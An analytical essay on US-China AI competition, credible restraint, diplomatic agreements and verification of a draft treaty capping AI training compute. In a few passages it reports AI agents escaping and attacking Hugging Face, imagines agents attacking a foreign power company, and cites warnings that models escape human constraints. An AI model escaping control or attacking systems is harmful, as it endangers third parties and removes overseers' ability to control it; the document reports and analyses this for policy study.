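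The race argument depends on the winner keeping its lead. Supporters say the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Recursive self-improvement might produce such an advantage, and the leader might then design new weapons or disable its rival's defences.

*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that such an advantage is probably impossible, mainly because of nuclear weapons. A country that wanted to dominate China or the United States would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to an acceptable level. It would need to find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, destroy nearly all of them at once, and intercept whatever the survivors launched. If even a few warheads got through, they could destroy its largest cities. Very advanced AI might eventually solve those problems, but the country would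 still have to build thousands of sensors and interceptors.

Experience so far also suggests that leads don't last. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a superpower. Epoch estimates that Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier in AI by an average of seven months. Recursive self-improvement could break that pattern. No country has been through it, so past leads are limited evidence of its effects.

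If winning were worth less, the prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt, in which a state does better to show restraint if its rival does too. For example, if racing alone were worth 3.2 instead of 4, because the rival would soon catch up, a state facing a restrained rival would expect 2.74 from racing and 3 from restraint, even with only a 5% chance of disaster.

The United States and China may have different goals for AI. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal was to use AI as a powerful tool, not to achieve artificial general intelligence. If he is right, and Beijing doesn't later adopt its companies' larger ambitions, China has less to gain from racing while the United States holds back than Washington assumes.

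### Making restraint credible

*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses a danger of winning the AI race. If foreign governments believed that the United States was about to gain the power to destroy them as states, they might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, or develop their own AI more recklessly to keep up. The paper examines how the United States could convince them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country could promise this while developing AI at full speed, so this kind of restraint is different from limiting development.

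The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The United States would make it now but have to keep it later, when AI might have made the country so powerful that today's penalties no longer mattered. Its intentions could also change, either because voters elected a different president or because overwhelming power tempted the current one.

These problems defeat most of the usual ways to make a promise credible. A public pledge puts a country's reputation at stake, but an aggressive government that valued dominance at 100 and its reputation at 10 would make the pledge and break it once it was strong enough. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid being attacked while it prepared. A deposit that the United States got back only by keeping its word would work better, but it would have to be worth more than dominance.

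The strongest assurance would be AI systems that cannot or will not help destroy another state. Developers don't yet know how to make models refuse such requests reliably, and a model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to them. A rival would also have to verify that the systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no secret ones.

*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore proposes combining several weaker measures. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, officials could make those commitments harder to reverse, and diplomats could hold regular talks. Limits built into chips might follow, though the technology could take several years to develop. If a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one or whether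 it would use one, these measures need only give that rival enough confidence to decide against war.

In the race model, a believable American promise makes coming second less frightening for China, which should make China less willing to cut safety. But the promise doesn't reassure Americans about what China would do if it won. China would have to make its own promise, and Americans would have the same reasons to doubt it.

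A promise to slow development would face some of the same problems. Because the chips would still be there, a new president could return to full speed within weeks, so Beijing might discount the promise. But being able to speed up again quickly also makes slowing down less dangerous for the United States.

### Keeping options open

Researchers at RAND, a think tank that has long advised the American armed forces, argue for keeping options open. Their argument is persuasive mainly because nobody knows p and q. Suppose that a rival is restraining itself and that the chance of disaster from racing alone is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. A state that commits to racing can expect a payoff of 2.75, while one that commits to restraint gets 3. A state that first learns the true figure can race if it is 5% and restrain itself if it is 20%, for an expected payoff of 3.25. Waiting to find out is therefore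 worthwhile if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 0.25.

A government could prepare for restraint without giving up any of its lead now. It could train evaluators and give itself the legal power to slow development while it kept building data centres and watching Chinese laboratories. It could then race or slow down, depending on how large the danger proved to be.

Hawks reply that only the largest possible lead is safe, because nobody can measure how much of it the United States could give up. Axios reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until the Chinese model Kimi K3 put those estimates in doubt overnight. The United States would learn about a secret Chinese project even later. If recursive self-improvement began there first, the United States might discover that it needed to speed up only after it was too late.

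Uncertainty about China's progress is a good reason not to plan on using all of an estimated lead, but it doesn't justify refusing to use any of it. It is also uncertain whether the next American model will be safe, and a government can restart idle chips but cannot undo a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead makes the race safer only because the leader uses it to take precautions, so a country that refuses to slow down however far ahead it is gets none of that benefit.

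## Can the United States and China agree on limits?

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to give up its position to the other. But an agreement has to satisfy both governments and the people each depends on at home.

### Deals that must pass at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam analysed this problem in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. Leaders who negotiate abroad have to bargain with each other and also win over whoever could block the deal at home, such as legislators, ministries or generals. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the agreements that would gain enough support at home. Two countries can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

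Suppose the two governments are bargaining only over how much larger the biggest American training run may be than the biggest Chinese one. If the Senate would accept any ratio of 3 or more, and Beijing any ratio up to 5, they can settle anywhere between 3 and 5. If the Senate insisted on at least 4, a deal would still be possible, on better terms for the United States. If the Senate insisted on 6, there would be no deal. A leader whose supporters are hard to satisfy can therefore get better terms, but is also more likely to fail to reach a deal.

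Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can defeat one. The 17 least populous states, where about 7% of Americans live, elect that many. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls showed that most Americans wanted it. A treaty that capped private companies' training runs would probably also need a statute to enforce it, which the House would have to pass too.

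A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, but a successor can drop the agreement just as easily. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both chambers, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers.

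Xi faces no comparable vote, because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies China's treaties, does not defy the party leadership. But he relies on the armed forces and the security services, and on provinces and companies that have invested heavily in AI. Outsiders can't tell how much any of them could block. If Chinese negotiators claimed that the generals would never accept foreign inspectors, the Americans would have no good way to check.

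Trump was probably the tightest constraint on an agreement in 2026. Putnam argues that a leader can refuse a deal that would pass at home. Trump has little reason to want one, because he thinks the United States is far ahead and would lose little if talks failed. If he changed his mind, he might win two-thirds of the Senate more easily than a Democrat would, since many Republicans who distrust arms control trust him.

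Foreign pressure can also change what is possible at home. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Each government included people who already wanted to do what the other governments were asking, and the summit helped them win the argument. A Chinese promise to test could help American officials who favour compulsory testing in the same way.

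### Whether an active public helps

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders can make more believable threats than autocrats, because voters punish a leader who backs down in public. Their promises should be more believable too. If a president secretly broke a limit on AI, an employee might leak it and Congress might investigate. More than 1,300 people at the leading companies have already signed a public statement of concern, so some of them would probably disclose a violation.

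Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that voters care more about whether they like a policy than whether a leader is consistent. If they are right, voters who believed China was winning would forgive a president for abandoning an agreement. The Iran nuclear deal is a warning, since Trump campaigned against it and won.

Even if the public helps hold governments to an agreement, it would do so less in China than in the United States. Chinese employees who exposed cheating by their government would risk prison, and the Soviet Union hid most of its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades under a similar system. American citizens would watch their own government's compliance, but Washington would have to rely on inspection and intelligence to check Beijing's. Chinese public opinion can still constrain leaders, but mostly by making compromise harder. In *Powerful Patriots*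 (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss found that Chinese leaders sometimes allow nationalist protests to show foreigners that concessions would be politically risky, and at other times suppress them to keep a deal possible.

Voters can also weaken their own negotiator, because Beijing has less reason to offer concessions if it expects American voters to force a slowdown anyway. If the public supported a slowdown that China matched but rejected a unilateral one, it would widen the range of agreements that could win approval at home without weakening the negotiator. Polls from 2026 are roughly consistent with the public holding these views, though few asked about a slowdown that China matched.

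### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The present talks began in New York on 20 September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. Including AI in trade talks makes it easier to bargain over AI and chips together, but it leaves the subject to officials who mainly deal with tariffs.

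Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. Both governments then published what they had agreed, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in a list of eight outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts nearly match. The countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", agreed to hold its next session in November (the White House wrote "by November"), and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Only the White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

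Neither government accepted a limit on anything it or its companies may build. The texts contain no compute threshold, no duty to test, no inspections and no penalties. They also leave the incident channel mostly undefined. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that in the talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

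A channel between the two governments could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The message would help only if American officials admitted the failure and Chinese officials answered the call and believed them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

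Trump played down the agreement. "We didn't spend that much time talking about it", ChinaTechNews quotes him as saying on 26 September, the day after the summit ended. He also said then that he would "rather not integrate" the two countries' efforts and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. These statements are compatible with the September texts, because countries can share warnings about accidents without sharing technology. They are harder to reconcile with any agreement that would require American companies to show their work to Chinese inspectors.

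Bessent has been more positive. In a speech in New York about a week before the next summit, he argued that the two countries should show how major powers can compete while leading responsibly, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also hoped to compare methods for testing large models, Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports.

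Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records no agreement on AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

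A week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A rule that a human must be "involved" is also weak if it lets an officer approve hundreds of targets chosen by an AI system. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the dialogue as scheduled for November, so the leaders' meeting apparently did not count as one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

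### How Beijing describes the danger

Xi's phrase about human control restates a position China took in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. A month later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Trump, by contrast, warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

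*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

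The best evidence that the concern is sincere is that it appeared in Qiushi. Party officials read the journal to learn what the leadership thinks, so an essay there is a poor way to influence Americans. Domestic safety standards would also impose costs on Chinese companies. The party has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China can act independently of it, and is unlikely to welcome an AI system that could.

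The tactical reading has good evidence too. Calls for cooperation help a country that is behind and make Washington look like the obstacle. Chinese officials regularly link cooperation to chips. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before Shenzhen, accused the Americans of contradicting themselves by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Supporting "human control" has also required no concessions from Beijing so far, and the phrase may partly mean the party's control over what chatbots tell people.

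Both readings are probably true. A government can fear losing control of AI and also notice that the remedy would help it catch up. Statements alone can't show which motive is stronger. Beijing would give better evidence by accepting a disadvantage, for instance by delaying a leading Chinese model over safety or letting foreigners inspect a data centre. An essay in Qiushi commits the government to neither. Still, a negotiator who can verify compliance doesn't need to know why the other side wants a deal.

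### Amodei's list of possible agreements

Amodei's plan for pacing ends with agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. He ranks the possible agreements from modest to ambitious: a ban on narrow dangerous uses, testing, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and full pacing.

Both governments would give up very little by banning the use of AI to make biological weapons, for example. They have already renounced the weapons, and neither wants terrorists to have them. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described would also belong at this level. Bans become harder to agree on as the forbidden activity becomes more useful. Both countries break into each other's computers, so neither is likely to give up AI-assisted hacking. Bans on use are also hard to enforce once a company has published a model's weights, as Chinese developers often do.

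Testing would require companies to act before they release a model, and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes it as the next topic for the dialogue. China already makes companies assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public, though mainly to control political content. Trump can offer only voluntary testing unless Congress passes a law, so the United States would have more trouble than China keeping a promise on testing. Each government would also have to trust the other's results. Sharing tests for hacking ability might reveal which weaknesses each government already knew about.

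A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would apply to work inside companies, which may yield no product to inspect. AI already helps with research at the leading developers, so negotiators could not just ban its use there. They would need a measure, such as the share of research computing that AI systems direct without a person's approval, and companies could reorganise their work to score well on it. The United States would also give up more than China, because its lead in chips would let it run more automated researchers. American officials would accept this only if they thought recursive self-improvement might escape their control as well as China's.

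The hardest question under full pacing is where each country should end up. If both countries' models may improve only at the same rate, the American lead of several months will last as long as the agreement does. If both must stop at the same ceiling, China will catch up. Chinese leaders would see a common rate as a way to lock in American superiority, much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, and opponents of a common ceiling could easily find the 34 senators needed to block a treaty. A compromise might let the gap shrink slowly, or compensate China for a lasting gap with access to chips. But the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

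Amodei's order makes sense if modest agreements build the trust that ambitious ones need. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, weeks before they agreed on the test ban. But a modest agreement can also reduce the pressure for a more ambitious one, as the test ban did. A deal on narrow uses looks possible now, and one on testing could follow if Congress made testing compulsory. A speed limit or full pacing would require a president who fears uncontrolled AI more than losing some of the US lead over China.

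### What other countries can add

A few other countries control steps in advanced chipmaking that neither the United States nor China can easily replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, two South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies supply much of the specialised chemicals and equipment. Together, these countries could in principle limit everyone's AI, for instance by selling only to buyers who report their large training runs.

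They have used this power against China but never against the United States. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their export rules in 2023 after American pressure. All four countries depend on the United States for security, and ASML also depends on American components. Refusing to supply new chips would not affect the millions already running, and it would encourage both powers to build their own factories. These countries are more likely to help with an agreement that Washington and Beijing have already made, by denying chips to companies that move elsewhere to avoid it.

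Other governments increasingly want AI of their own, so an agreement between the United States and China could need their help. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) describes India, Japan and Canada moving towards domestic control of chips, data, energy and skilled workers. Some of them distrust American suppliers, and some want models that work well in their own languages. The Biden administration gave them another reason in January 2025, when it announced a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. If the United States and China slowed down while a dozen other countries kept building, both would worry about being overtaken.

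Frazier proposes agreements under which countries share technology by default. Countries that accept more transparency and regular inspections would receive more advanced technology and preferential access to chips. Frazier wants to discourage an arms race, not cap training, but the same bargain could reward countries for joining a limit. The bargain would work only if the countries that control the chips offered them, and if governments that want independence accepted inspectors in return.

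Middle powers, which have some influence but no frontier AI industry to match the leaders', could also act as a group. The European Union can set conditions for selling models to some 450 million people, and Britain, Japan, Canada and others run institutes that test frontier models. If the conditions are strict, a company could withhold a model from Europe and keep training its successor, so control over market access gives these countries more influence over products than over the race to build more advanced models. Their institutes may be more useful, because Beijing might accept test results from Singapore that it would reject from the US Commerce Department.

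The United Nations is the widest forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. It appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. China, which wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, supported the process. In September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to adopt guardrails, and Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" the same week.

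The General Assembly can't bind either power, and each can veto Security Council resolutions. Governments also restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes the subject on which Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen. But the two governments disagree partly about how likely a disaster is, and the panel includes scientists from both countries. If those scientists jointly found that recursive self-improvement was close to escaping control, it would be harder for Washington to dismiss the finding as a Chinese tactic, or for Beijing to dismiss it as an American excuse for staying ahead.

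## Could an agreement be verified and enforced, and for how long?

Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted to limit AI, neither would trust the other to comply without checks. One of the most detailed plans for checking compliance is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, but they wrote out the articles in full, so readers can see where each could fail.

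### The draft treaty, step by step

The treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. Existing models may stay in use, but further training on them may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. The cap is deliberately below the state of the art, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Other treaty advocates would set the cap far higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found a thousandfold range, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, among the four proposals that gave a number.

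To prevent secret training, each country must register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared sites. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, used efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24.

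At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and measure electricity and network traffic. They would also rerun some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the treaty would normally receive none.

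A cap on compute achieves little if researchers keep learning to train more capable AI with less compute. The treaty therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across separate sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The restrictions cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

Under the treaty, a country accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If its explanation is inadequate, the penalties start with closer monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, other members may sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and everyone else is asked not to treat this as aggression.

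The treaty's weakest article may be the one on inspecting suspected secret sites. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry into its biological weapons. A veto would still arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep spying on each other.

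### What inspectors can already do

Inspectors already use many of these methods on nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes aren't used to make weapons, operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals. Tracking new AI chips also looks realistic, because few companies can make them.

Finding hidden chips is much harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of a treaty to fail first. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One researcher tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images, and it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one. All of this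 applies only when nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Satellites easily find sites about 600 times larger than the treaty's limit of 16 chips. Finding smaller sites would depend on sales records and informants. At the chip speeds assumed in the treaty proposal, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in about 12 days, and one of 10,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Public information already links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are the most likely to remain untraced.

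Once inspectors know where chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware-based methods. Cloud companies' billing records and rough measurements of electricity use are available now. But the methods a treaty would depend on most are the least developed: meters built into chips, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits by itself. Secure meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's stock of chips.

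Experiments from 2026 are promising but at an early stage. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to a chip's power supply and compared the current with recordings of permitted work. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the periods containing hidden training, even when the training was disguised. However, Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model, and the method fails if the recordings of permitted work can't be trusted. A frontier data centre holds a hundred thousand chips or more, and its operators may have a government's help in deceiving inspectors.

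*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's cables. A device, which exists only as a design, would record a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the centre, without revealing the content to inspectors. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to show, in a secure facility, that the data behind them matched the declared work. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

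Governments could practise verification by enforcing export controls on chips, even without an agreement to limit AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests having auditors direct live video tours of data centres, or demand that a buyer return certain chips at short notice to prove it still has them.

Research leaves the fewest traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the technical advances used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop, which is half the number the draft treaty lets anyone own unregistered. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more chips, so inspectors would be more likely to detect the later stages. They could also monitor researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance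 the frontier. Monitoring people would no longer help if AI systems took over the research, because a government could secretly run a copy of an AI researcher far more easily than it could hide a famous scientist.

### How much cheating must inspectors catch?

Sceptics about a treaty say that no inspection would catch a determined cheat. Inspection can still deter cheating without being perfect. If a country gains G by cheating undetected, loses L if caught, and faces a chance d of detection, cheating pays only when

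(1 − d) × G > d × L

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, as it might be for a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, the chance has to exceed about 91%. Four independent detection methods, each with a 50% chance of catching a violation, would together catch it 94% of the time. They would not be fully independent, though, because a state that hides a building from satellites will also choose loyal staff, who are less likely to report it.

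A slowdown would be easier to protect from cheating than a complete halt. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US-Chinese deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would keep building larger systems, but slowly, in what the plan calls a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the plan treats inspection as affordable because about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and inspection equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. *AI 2040* also argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects keep advancing, but under a complete halt even slow progress would eventually put the secret project ahead.

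### Why a compute threshold decays

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as training methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ r^t

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four years. If it improves sixtyfold each year, the same model would need about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP after two years. The table shows how long the treaty's limits would keep such a model out of reach.

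| Yearly improvement | Time until the model falls below the 10^24 cap | Time until it needs no approval (10^22) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The threefold rate used in the treaty proposal comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their data were consistent with halving times from five to 14 months, or yearly efficiency gains from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold. *The Closing Window* also cites later estimates and gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold.

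The range is wide partly because the effect of better methods is hard to separate from that of better data and larger budgets. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Scher cites evidence that the value of several of the most important advances depends on the scale of training, so rates measured on the largest models may overstate what someone with a small hidden cluster would gain. On the other hand, if AI is now speeding up its own development, rates from before 2024 may be too low.

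The treaty restricts research to slow this decay. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its former pace, the model in the table would stay above the cap for about 42 years at the threefold rate and 11 years at the sixtyfold rate. Both the guess and the assumption that progress would slow in proportion to effort are shaky, but without some limit on research the cap would probably last only a few years.

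### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, asks in *The Closing Window* what would happen if governments waited and then wanted to restrain AI. He groups the ways they could lose that option under hardware, thresholds, dangerous models and political feasibility.

Chips may spread until too many are untracked for an agreement to be verified. Governments might cause this themselves by stockpiling chips before a ban or hiding them at military sites. Compute thresholds fail when developers can train a dangerous model below them, either by using more efficient methods or by spreading training across small clusters.

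A dangerous model would be hard to eliminate once it had been trained. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The files for a leading open model take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A government that deleted such a model could not prove that no copy survived. Once a sufficiently dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor what people ran on small clusters as well as what companies trained on large ones.

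Political obstacles are mostly easier to reverse. A state that refuses inspectors can later admit them, and voters can turn against AI companies. Barnett considers a society's dependence on AI difficult, but not impossible, to reverse.

These arguments sharpen a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

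Frontier AI in late 2026 is somewhere between those stages. The attack on Hugging Face gave people evidence beyond forecasts, and investors have already staked enormous sums on continued progress. Dependence on AI obstructs some limits more than others. A cap on new training runs would let hospitals and companies keep the models they already use. But the draft treaty requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, which would cut off everyone who relies on them. Better verification would therefore reduce the economic cost of a treaty as well as the risk of cheating.

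Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Barnett's recommendations fit that advice fairly well, since governments could track chips, keep chip production concentrated and fund monitoring methods without stopping any AI development. The draft treaty fits it badly, because the United States and China must both agree before the council can loosen any restriction, and a country that leaves must first give up or disable its large clusters. If the danger turned out to be small, a rule designed to be hard to repeal would delay new medicines and other benefits. The treaty's drafters would answer that human extinction is irreversible, while an unnecessary halt can be ended, even if slowly.

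Barnett adds that nobody would see the point of no return coming, which he takes as a reason to act early. But this also means nobody can show that the point is near, and officials who hear the warning every year may stop believing it.

### A state that refuses

A coalition led by the United States and China could put strong pressure on most countries by imposing sanctions and refusing to sell them chips. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country without its own chip factories would fall steadily behind. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear bomb, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons program.

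Sabotage and force have a mixed record too. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Such attacks can delay a programme without ending it, and a government that expects another has good reason to build its next site underground.

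None of these enforcement measures works well against the United States or China. China makes some AI chips of its own, both countries can withstand sanctions, and both have nuclear weapons. The treaty proposal mentions a stronger guarantee, under which each country could install switches in the other's data centres that could shut them down permanently. This would make cheating much less attractive, but each government would be giving its main rival power over a large part of its economy.

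*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the project, first with spies or hackers and if necessary with missiles. Knowing this, each side would hold back from seeking such a lead. The paper argues that this is already roughly the situation, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. It recommends that governments make the arrangement more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

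Critics object that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows which training run will produce a decisive advantage, so a government would have to guess which one to attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to strike first, possibly at a nuclear power. Hacking might delay a well-protected project by only a few weeks. A government that feared sabotage would also disperse and hide its chips, which would make later inspections harder.

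The defenders' best reply is that the threat exists whether or not anyone approves of it, because a government convinced that it is about to lose its independence may attack. The danger of a mistaken attack is then an argument for inspections, since a country that can see what its rival's chips are doing has less reason to bomb them on suspicion.

### The cost to a free society

Critics of *AI 2040* call its proposed rules for chips a global panopticon. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them to American rules for addictive medicines. Manufacturers and large buyers would register and accept inspections, prices might rise by a few per cent, and nobody would need a licence for a laptop. The essay notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers vet certain customers and certify their physical security, and that hardly anyone complained.

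The comparison holds for the factories and large data centres, which are few and belong to big companies. The essay acknowledges that companies could no longer train new models whose weights anyone can download, which is a real drawback. The draft treaty would also cover smaller operators. A university laboratory with 24 H100 chips would have to register them and might have to move them into someone else's data centre.

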